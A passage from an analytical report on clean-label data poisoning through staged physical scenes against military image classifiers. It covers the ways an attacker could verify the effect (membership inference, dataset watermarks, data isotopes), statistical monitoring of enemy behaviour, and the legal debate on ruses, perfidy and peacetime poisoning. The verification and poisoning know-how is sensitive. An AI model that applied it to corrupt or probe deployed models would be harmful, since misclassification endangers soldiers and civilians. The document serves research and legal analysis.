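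The defender may not need real photographs of every combination. Wenger and colleagues trained models on pictures with sunglasses and bandanas pasted in, and the real accessories then fooled the models about as well as pasted ones did. If models can learn a false link from pasted objects and apply it to real ones, pasted objects can probably help to break such a link too. The defender would have to guess which objects to paste, or vary many of them at random. Too much variation could also reduce accuracy, because an object's surroundings are often real evidence of what it is.

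## How the attacker could find out whether the model was affected

A defender who adds pictures of trucks beside containers to the training data may break a false link the model had learned, without knowing it existed. The force that placed the containers wouldn't know the link was broken and might keep relying on them.

### Five steps out of sight

The attacker knows what it staged and may know when a satellite passed over. It can't see whether the enemy photographed the scene, kept the picture, labelled it as expected or trained on it, or whether that training still affects the current version of the model. The table gives an invented probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Only the fourth step, training on the picture, has a comparable published figure: about 59 percent of the objects in the xView dataset are in its training portion.

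| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy photographs the scene | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| The picture survives selection | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| An analyst gives it the expected label | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| The enemy trains on it | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| It still matters in the current version | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Each step could plausibly succeed, but the whole chain succeeds only about one time in ten. The force wouldn't know these numbers either. If it knew only that each step had a 50 to 90 percent chance of success, the chance of the whole chain succeeding could be anywhere from 3 to 59 percent.

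Staging more scenes helps less than it seems to, because the scenes share some steps. If each of 20 scenes passes or fails the first four steps independently, the chance that at least one enters the training set is about 99 percent. But none of them can reach the model if the enemy hasn't retrained it, so the chance that at least one does stays near 50 percent. On average, about two of the 20 would reach the model, far fewer than most published attacks used. These estimates also cover only whether the poison reaches the model, not whether it has any effect. In the face experiments, correctly labelled sunglasses reached the model every time and usually changed nothing.

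### Rehearsal on surrogate models

The force can photograph its own scenes from a drone, label the pictures correctly, and train surrogate models with and without them. This test skips all five steps because the force itself adds the pictures to the surrogates' training set.

The force would learn more from a failed rehearsal than from a successful one. If a scene had no effect on several surrogates at a generous poison rate, it would probably have none on the enemy's model. A scene that worked on the surrogates might still fail on the enemy's model, since digital poisons often failed on networks that differed from the surrogate only in their weights. The force could also use rehearsals to measure how much the error rate varies between models trained on the same clean data, which it would need to know before attributing a change to the poison.

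### Testing a captured model

Some weapons carry their own models. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone whose on-board computer uses image recognition to find targets. A force that recovered such a computer intact might be able to copy the model's weights. But a drone's model may be older than the one that analyses satellite images, or have been trained on different data, so a finding about one might not apply to the other.

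With a working copy of the model, the force could test it on pictures of trucks with and without containers and count the mistakes. That would be the best available evidence of whether containers mislead this model, but it would not show that the staging was responsible, because the model may have learned the same link from the enemy's ordinary pictures. The cause may not matter to an attacker who only wants to exploit the fault, but it would matter to one deciding whether to continue staging.

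People who suspect a company of training a model on their photographs have a similar problem, and researchers have developed several tests for them. *SoK* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) surveys 27 papers on such tests. All the tests require some access to the model, but most need only its answers to queries, while some need its weights.

### Membership inference

Models often respond differently to pictures they were trained on, for example with more confident predictions. Membership inference uses this difference to judge whether a given picture was in the training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise the difference and needed only query access to the target model. They showed that models trained through commercial services, including Google's and Amazon's, could be vulnerable.

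The method has trouble when most of the pictures it checks were never in the training set. Let p be the share of checked pictures that the model did train on, TPR the share of those that the test flags, and FPR the share of the others that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged pictures that really were in the training set is

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

If p is 10 percent, a test that flags half the training pictures and 5 percent of the others has a precision of 53 percent. To reach 95 percent precision while still flagging half the training pictures, the test could flag only about 0.3 percent of the others.

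*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) used that 95 percent standard and a p of 10 percent to review the best-known attacks. It concluded that membership inference is a weak threat to privacy under realistic conditions. The attacks work best on overfitted models, which do much better on their training pictures than on new ones, and developers try to avoid overfitting. A force could act on weaker evidence than a privacy regulator would want, and a model might overfit a class with only 149 examples, but the force would still have to treat a positive result as a hint.

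The force also lacks the enemy's photograph and would have to test its own picture of the same scene. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that these tests often flag pictures that merely resemble training pictures. This could help the force if it wants to know whether any photograph of its depot was in the training set. But if the enemy also had older photographs of the depot without the staging, the test might not distinguish them from photographs of the staged scene.

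The force also can't easily work out how often the test would give a false alarm. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out that this would take models that are identical except for the disputed data, which an outsider can't make without knowing the rest of the training set. The researchers recommend planting special test examples, marking the data in advance, or extracting training data from the model.

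Having the weights allows a different approach. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, start from a theoretical result about networks trained until they fit their data. The weights θ of such a network are approximately a weighted sum over its training pictures,

θ ≈ Σ λᵢgᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of picture i's margin, the lead of the correct class's score over the next best. Their program computes gᵢ for every candidate picture and solves for the λ values. A large λᵢ suggests that the model trained on picture i. The largest values go to pictures near a decision boundary, which is where a successful staged scene would probably lie.

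The method does not require knowledge of how the defender trained the model, which rival methods rely on heavily. It does require a pool of candidate pictures that contains the training set or a good part of it, though Golbari and colleagues report competitive results when the pool held only 10 percent of the training pictures. A photographed force would have such a pool only if the enemy had trained partly on public images.

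Researchers have begun to study cases closer to captured military equipment. *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning* (2026) applies the method to models of overhead images. It focuses on query access, on the grounds that this is more realistic than full access to the weights. For an army, access to the weights may be more realistic, since the enemy's servers won't answer its queries but a crashed drone might contain the weights. If the weights were locked inside a chip, the approach in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026), which uses a device's power consumption, might be relevant.

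### Marking the data in advance

A dataset watermark is a change to the data that leaves a recognisable trace in any model trained on it. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) choose a random direction u in feature space for each class. They alter the pixels of some pictures to move their features slightly along u, without changing the labels. Training then tends to turn w, the last layer's weights for that class, towards u.

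The test measures the cosine of the angle between u and w. In a model trained without the marks, this cosine averages 0 with a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of features. With 1,024 features, the standard deviation is about 0.03. A cosine of 0.125 would then be four standard deviations above zero, and one that high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests. If the defender has trained a new backbone, the investigator must first use ordinary pictures to align its features with those of the marking network.

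Sablayrolles and colleagues could detect marks on 1 percent of ImageNet's training pictures when they had the model's weights. They needed marks on about 20 percent when they had only the model's loss on marked and unmarked pictures, and about 2 percent when they trained a copy of the model from its full outputs. Even with the weights, they needed marks on about 10 percent when the marks came from a network trained on a different kind of picture. The model relied more on the mark in difficult classes, as the 1 − p rule would predict.

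*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes a way to test whether a model was trained on altered data, using only the model's ten most likely answers for each picture. The test uses secret "keys", which are pictures of random noise with randomly chosen labels. Gradient matching is used to alter 0.1 percent of ImageNet's pictures so that a model trained on the dataset gives the keys those labels. With 1,000 classes, an unmarked model has a 1 percent chance of including a key's label among its ten answers. It would do so for at least three of ten keys about once in 8,800 tests.

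Models trained on the marked data got 87.5 percent of the keys right by this measure when the owner had used the same type of network and training, but only about 10 percent when both were different. The test would be harder on a military model with few classes. With the 38 classes of Maven's early work, an unmarked model would include the right label among its top ten answers 26 percent of the time by chance. The force would therefore have to count only the top answer, which the marked models usually got wrong.

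These marks are computed pixel changes, so a force can't stage them. *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (Wenger, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a method much closer to what a force could stage. It is for people who control neither the labels nor the training, and in one version the mark is an object that someone wears while being photographed.

The investigator later gives the model pictures of other people with the object, and pictures with a different object that was not in the training set. If the first object raises the probability of the marked person's name more than the second does, the model probably trained on the marked photographs. The test can detect a rise too small to change the model's answer, such as from 1 to 10 percent. The second object matters as a control because when Sablayrolles and colleagues tried blending a noise pattern into pictures as a mark, the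 trained model responded to any similar noise.

The team tested real objects on a face recogniser with 540 people. The object appeared in a quarter of one person's pictures, or between 5 and 11 photographs.

| Object | Correctly detected | An absent object wrongly detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 90% | 0% |
| Coloured dots | 50% | 20% |
| White tape | 45% | 30% |
| Tattoo | 25% | 75% |
| Bandana | 0% | 100% |

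Only the sunglasses gave a reliable result, and the team had to accept much weaker statistical evidence than in its digital tests. Still, the result is direct evidence that a real object in correctly labelled photographs can leave a measurable trace. A force that found this trace would know its pictures had entered the training set, and the trace could be there even if the model made no extra mistakes.

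### Which city trained the model?

Lanier and colleagues, whose patches failed to hide buildings in Shanghai, also tried to infer where a model's training images came from. They trained three building classifiers, one each on satellite images of Rio de Janeiro, Shanghai and Las Vegas. They report that they could identify the city each model was trained on by measuring its loss on pictures from all three cities and choosing the city with the lowest loss.

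One defence was to train the classifiers on outlines of the images, which removed colours and fine detail that differ between cities. This stopped the inference in two of three cases and improved accuracy in two of three.

The test was much easier than the problem a force would face, because it had only three candidates and each model had trained on a single city. The Rio images also had coarser pixels than the others, so resolution may have contributed to the differences in loss. A military model trained on hundreds of places would be harder to trace to any one of them, and tracing it to a single staged depot would be harder still. The test requires access to the model itself and labelled images of each candidate place.

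| Method | Access to the model | What else the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Queries | The picture in question, and usually other models for comparison |
| Golbari and colleagues | Weights | A pool containing at least part of the training set |
| Radioactive data | Weights, or outputs if many pictures carry marks | Pixel changes made before training |
| Data taggants | Top ten answers | Pixel changes made before training |
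| Data isotopes | Queries, preferably with probabilities | A digital mark or a real object in the pictures |
| Lanier and colleagues | The model itself | Labelled images from every candidate place |

### Watching what the enemy does

Without access to the model, the force can watch how the enemy treats the objects it photographs. In battlefield deceptions, watching the enemy's response sometimes gives a clear answer. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes making a fake radio call near Pokrovsk in January 2025, pretending to be in a trench whose ownership was uncertain. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed person leave a bunker and search the trench. The Ukrainians already knew that the Russians were listening, and the search showed them that the Russians held the trench.

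That reaction followed one lie within minutes and had few other plausible causes. A staged scene might affect a model months later, and the enemy could respond by doing nothing. The enemy may leave a truck alone because the model missed it, but also because they had no missile to spare or preferred to keep watching. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, notes that he saw people react to his call but has only proposed that deception would affect automated classifiers.

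The force could look for a pattern over many cases. Suppose the enemy's model normally misses 15 percent of trucks, and the force wants to know whether containers have raised this to 30 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The number of trials is roughly

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

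where p₀ is 0.15 and p₁ is 0.30. The answer is 43, if the force can see in every case whether the model missed the truck.

Suppose the force misreads 30 percent of the outcomes, in either direction. A true miss rate of 15 percent would then appear as 36 percent (0.15 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.3), and a true rate of 30 percent would appear as 42 percent. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 6, and the force needs about 400 trials. At five a week, that would take a year and a half, and the enemy might retrain the model in the meantime.

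A human analyst who also checks the images makes the poison's effect harder to see. If the model misses 15 percent of trucks without the poison and 30 percent with it, and the analyst finds half of those, the enemy overlooks 7.5 percent without the poison and 15 percent with it. The force may also have to measure the normal rate of overlooked trucks itself, using trucks without containers.

| What the force knows | Trials with clear outcomes | Trials with 30% misread |
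|---|---|---|
| The normal miss rate | 43 | About 400 |
| Nothing in advance, so it tests trucks with and without containers | 95 of each | About 820 of each |
| The normal rate, but an analyst catches half the misses | 96 | About 1,540 |

All these figures assume independent trials. Ten trucks in one satellite image are closer to one trial than to ten, because they share the weather, the camera and probably the analyst.

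If the force captured the model, it would avoid most of this trouble. It would see the model's outputs without an analyst in between, and could run hundreds of trials in an afternoon.

### Feedback in military deception

Military planners have long treated feedback as part of a deception. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) lists ten maxims from a 1981 CIA research project, including that accurate feedback makes a deception more likely to succeed. NATO doctrine requires planners to ask whether their own forces can collect information to confirm that the enemy has been deceived. American doctrine adds that a deception must lead the enemy commander to a particular decision, not just a false belief. Poisoning a model meets both requirements poorly, because its effect is hard to confirm and may never reach a commander.

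The British had unusually good feedback on their deceptions in the Second World War because they could read much of Germany's secret radio traffic. In April 1943 they left a body carrying false papers off the coast of Spain, to suggest that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia instead of Sicily. About two weeks later, codebreakers read a German message warning of landings in Greece, so the planners knew before the invasion that the false story had reached the German command.

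Even then, they couldn't tell how much of the warning was due to the papers, because Hitler already feared an attack in the Balkans. The first CIA maxim is to exploit this kind of existing belief. A force that exploited a link already present in the enemy's training data would have the same difficulty separating its own effect from that of the existing link.

For a poisoned model, the equivalent of the German message would be a report about the data or the model, such as a list of training sites, a retraining order or a complaint about false detections. In the example chain, a reliable report that the enemy had trained on the staged pictures would raise the chance that the pictures still mattered from 10 to 50 percent, but it would not show whether the model now made the intended mistake. A complaint that the model kept classifying trucks as sheds would be much stronger evidence, but it would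 probably mean that the enemy was about to fix the fault.

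## What military writers and lawyers claim for poisoning by staged scenes

Some military writers recommend data poisoning even though its effects are hard to confirm, and others warn that their own side is vulnerable to it. Most are thinking of a hacked database, a compromised engineer or a doctored public dataset. They say little about a force that can only rearrange what the enemy photographs.

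### A covert weapon

Much of the legal debate has appeared on Articles of War, a website run by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues there in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should poison the training data of adversaries such as China and Russia, in peacetime if necessary, so that their drones might misidentify American vehicles. The United States would do this as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress.

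Conti's plan depends on access. He thinks a compromised engineer on the other side would be the hardest and riskiest route but the most likely to work. He also suggests cyber operations and placing agents in foreign laboratories, military contractors or data repositories. He mentions clean-label attacks once, in a list of techniques that could work against either side, and doesn't explain how anyone would alter the pictures. He comes closest to staging when he says that reconnaissance data someone has already tampered with could bias an enemy's model, especially if camouflage or decoys support it.

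He cites no experiment. He does caution planners to claim only that poisoning may make misidentification more likely, not that it ensures it. Even that claim needs qualifying for staged scenes, because real sunglasses in correctly labelled photographs usually had no effect on a face recogniser.

Conti argues that poisoning can work even if the model doesn't fail, because enemy commanders who suspect it may stop trusting their models and go back to slower human judgement. A force might get this benefit from staged scenes that had no technical effect, or even from a rumour about them. But a suspicious enemy would also check its data more carefully, so this benefit conflicts with the secrecy Conti wants.

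### A painted ship and a stop sign

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) is a memorandum for defenders from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, supported by the national cyber directorate and the defence ministry. It mainly argues that an enemy need not break into a classified network if it can corrupt a public dataset or model that military developers reuse. For example, some image collections are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired address and put a different picture there without changing the list. This works on pictures gathered from the web, but not on an army's own satellite photographs, which have no web address for an outsider to buy.

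The memorandum also gives an example that resembles staging, in which satellite-image software classifies any ship with a certain painted symbol as "friendly". Hershkovitz lists it under feature collision and gradient matching. Both methods need computed changes to training pictures, and painting the ship supplies only the trigger. Hershkovitz doesn't say how the attacker would get those changes into the enemy's files. The example is hypothetical, like the others in the same table.

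In the section on military systems, Hershkovitz cites an experiment in which Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign and a model classified it as a speed-limit sign. He presents this as an example of how a simple pattern can activate a hidden fault in a "poisoned or brittle" model. Nobody had poisoned that model, so the experiment is evidence about evasion.

The memorandum calls data poisoning a practical method, no longer hypothetical. Its four main cases are a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016, manipulation of Wikipedia and a web image collection, a Russian-linked network that spreads content for language models to absorb, and a study of a model that sets drug doses. All four are civilian, and none involves a physical scene. Hershkovitz also warns that a poisoned satellite classifier could go unchecked for months because its output is hard to verify. That seems too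 pessimistic for military vehicles while American analysts still scan so much imagery by hand.

Other writers explain why an army would want to corrupt an enemy's data, but they don't show that staging scenes could do it. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target*, published in Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy, with potentially serious consequences for civilian users too. They note that the US military uses the Maven Smart System for targeting decisions, among other tasks, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI decision tools. The more an army relies on such tools, the more an enemy could gain by corrupting them, but greater reliance doesn't make a staged scene, such as a parked container, more effective at corrupting them.

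A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) criticizes the Pentagon for funding tools to detect fake images and audio while adversaries poison the models that analysts use to tell real from fake. It is about disinformation, and it concedes that outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon has encountered such poisoning in its own systems.

### Decoys that work at once

Physical deception is well documented in the war in Ukraine, but it is of a different kind. Maurin describes the unarmed drones, made of foam or wood, that Russia has sent along with armed ones since 2024. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar so strongly that the drone resembles an armed Shahed on a radar screen. According to media reports he cites, decoys made up half of the drones in these attacks.

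The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500 each, so it may now spend less to shoot down a decoy than Russia spends to build one. Ukraine has also built its own long-range decoy.

Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports that Russian forces have put mannequins in trenches as decoys. An AI system that mistakes a mannequin for a soldier could waste ammunition on it.

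A decoy of this kind has to fool a radar, a model or a soldier when it is used. It works without any retraining, and retraining helps the side being deceived because, as Maurin points out, a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a fake it already knows. A decoy has also failed once an analyst labels it correctly, whereas clean-label poisoning depends on correct labels. Mannequins that reached the enemy's training data might still affect a later model, as dummy trucks might, but there is no sign that Russia intends this.

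Maurin judges a decoy by whether the enemy spends more on it than the deceiver did, and whether it gives the deceiver more freedom of action. Commanders can estimate both for a decoy drone soon after an attack, but would struggle to do so for a scene meant to change a model months later.

No armed force is publicly known to have staged scenes to corrupt the later training of an enemy's models. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a force would keep such an attempt secret and might never learn whether it had worked.

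### Ruses and perfidy

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), the main treaty on deception in war, permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The United States has not joined it. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) writes that countermeasures against enemy technology are generally lawful ruses, and treats those aimed at AI as a new version of an old practice. Repainting a roof or parking a container beside a truck would normally count as such a ruse.

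Kwik distinguishes poisoning, which needs some access to the enemy's system, from "adversarial inputs", which need none because they only change what the system observes. Poisoning by staged scenes combines the two because the force changes only its own surroundings, but the effect comes through training. The closest case he describes is an adversary who leaves tampered data on the internet for careless developers to collect.

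The treaty forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by first making them believe that the law protects you and then betraying that trust. A soldier who pretends to be a civilian to get close and shoot commits perfidy. In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024), Kwik imagines soldiers whose sunglasses make an autonomous tank classify them as Red Cross staff, so they can walk up and destroy it. He leaves open whether anyone can betray a machine's trust, and whether the answer changes if a commander relies on the machine's output. The soldiers may also know that the tank doesn't shoot them without knowing what label it has given them.

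A force that stages scenes would have the same difficulty. It might want the enemy's model to overlook its trucks, but the model could learn to classify them as civilian trucks instead, and the force couldn't tell which had happened. Clean-label staging also doesn't deceive the analyst who labels the scenes, so any trust the force betrayed would be the model's or that of a commander who later relied on the model.

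The next table applies these rules to staged scenes. This is an inference, since the lawyers discuss other kinds of deception.

| What the enemy's model does | Likely legal treatment |
|---|---|
| Overlooks a military truck | A lawful ruse, much like camouflage |
| Calls a military truck civilian, and the truck only escapes | Probably not perfidy, because nobody is killed, injured or captured through the deception |
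| Calls a military truck a Red Cross vehicle, and its crew uses this to kill enemy soldiers | Perfidy if the rule covers deceiving a machine, which is unsettled |
| Calls civilian trucks missile launchers, as the force intended | An unlawful attack on civilians, by Kwik's reasoning |
| Calls civilian trucks missile launchers by accident | Disputed; it may depend on what harm the force could foresee |

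Painting a real red cross on a military truck would be unlawful in any case, because the treaty separately bans misuse of the emblem.

### If the model picks out civilians

A model that has learned to associate containers with missile launchers might also pick out a haulage company's yard. Kwik illustrates this danger with a fictional story in which an army gives villagers toy turtles. A pattern on the shells makes the enemy's automatic sentry guns classify the turtles as rifles, and the guns kill dozens of people. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed such a turtle in 2017, and Google's image classifier classified it as a rifle with about 90 percent confidence, even when they turned it. But this too was evasion, so it isn't evidence about poisoning.

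In law, an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, so a force can attack a model in the computer scientist's sense without carrying out an attack in the legal sense. Kwik argues that handing out the turtles would be an attack in the legal sense, carried out through the enemy's guns, because the army wanted civilians to die. He proposes deciding such cases by what whoever used a countermeasure knew about the harm and whether they intended it.

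Many cases would be less clear than the turtle example. A force may want the enemy to waste its shots and not care what they hit. Kwik calls this an "agnostic false positive". His example is the false intelligence that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian districts by mistake. The British presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets, not to have homes destroyed.

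William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, puts more weight on control. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), he writes that there is a strong case for treating a state as the attacker if it takes over an enemy missile and uses it to cause harm. If the state only deflects the missile, without aiming it at something else, the violence is arguably still attributable to the side that fired it. He calls these preliminary thoughts. On this view, a force that staged scenes would seldom be the attacker, because it never controls the model. Under Kwik's approach, the force could be responsible more often, because harm can be foreseeable even to a force that doesn't control the model.

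It is hard to say how much harm the force could foresee. The force has no access to the enemy's model and can't predict particular mistakes. But if it chose a shipping container as its trigger, it would know that civilians use containers everywhere. The treaty also requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, so the force would have duties towards them even if its staging did not legally count as an attack.

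Conti suggests designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. That would be difficult with ordinary objects, since a model trained to react to a false beard also reacted to things that looked like one. He also warns that if a corrupted system killed civilians, the enemy might blame the United States.

The enemy would still be responsible for its own decisions, and could not excuse bombing a civilian truck just by showing that someone had misled its model. Kwik stresses that countermeasures don't reduce the attacking side's duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and take precautions. Major Emily Bobenrieth, another US Army lawyer, reports similar conclusions from an expert panel in Articles of War's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict for AI-Enabled Cyber Operations* (2025). The panel said that states must protect the data behind such systems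 from poisoning, and that commanders must watch for signs that a system is behaving in unintended ways.

### Before a war starts

A force would have to stage its scenes in peacetime to affect a model that an enemy uses at the start of a war. The law of armed conflict mostly does not apply in peacetime, so the legality of the poisoning depends largely on how a state reaches the other side's data.

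Gary Corn and Eric Jensen examine cyber operations against Chinese training data in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a summary of their 2024 book chapter. They think poisoning the data would probably not be a use of force, which the UN Charter restricts. It might still be unlawful intervention if the United States used it to coerce China in matters that are China's to decide. They compare cyber sabotage to espionage, which no rule of international law bans outright. They say they are not advocating such operations.

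Staging on home territory avoids most of these questions. A state that repaints its own depot doesn't enter a foreign network, recruit a foreign engineer or cross a border, and the other state chooses to take the photographs. Boothby writes that non-forceful precautions against another state's AI-enabled weapons are not in themselves a use of force, provided they don't harm third countries. He doesn't discuss training data, but by the same reasoning, staging scenes in peacetime would probably be as lawful as putting a dummy aircraft on one's own airfield.

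Samuel White, of the National University of Singapore, thinks the law is too lax about this period. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), he argues that poisoning differs from older sabotage because its harm may come long afterwards, spread into civilian systems and be impossible to undo. The law of war doesn't apply retroactively to the original act. He would draw on the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 under which principles of humanity protect people in cases that treaties don't cover. He accepts that most lawyers confine the clause to armed conflict, and that it would supply no precise rules.

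White cites Bobenrieth as having found a legal gap, but Bobenrieth ends her article by saying that the question for now "is not where the law is lacking". The panel she describes thought AI made existing duties more complex without changing how the law applies. White and Bobenrieth may disagree less than this suggests, because the panel was discussing armed conflict, and White also thinks the law works fairly well once fighting has begun.

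White would ask whether poisoning foreseeably damages civilian systems or makes it harder to obey the law of war later. A staged depot would probably damage civilian systems less than a corrupted public dataset would, although commercial satellites also photograph depots and companies may train civilian models on the pictures. The second concern applies more strongly, because the force staging the scene is trying to make a military model confuse one kind of vehicle with another, which may make the model worse at sparing civilians. But the law permits ordinary camouflage and decoys, which can also cause an enemy to hit the wrong thing.
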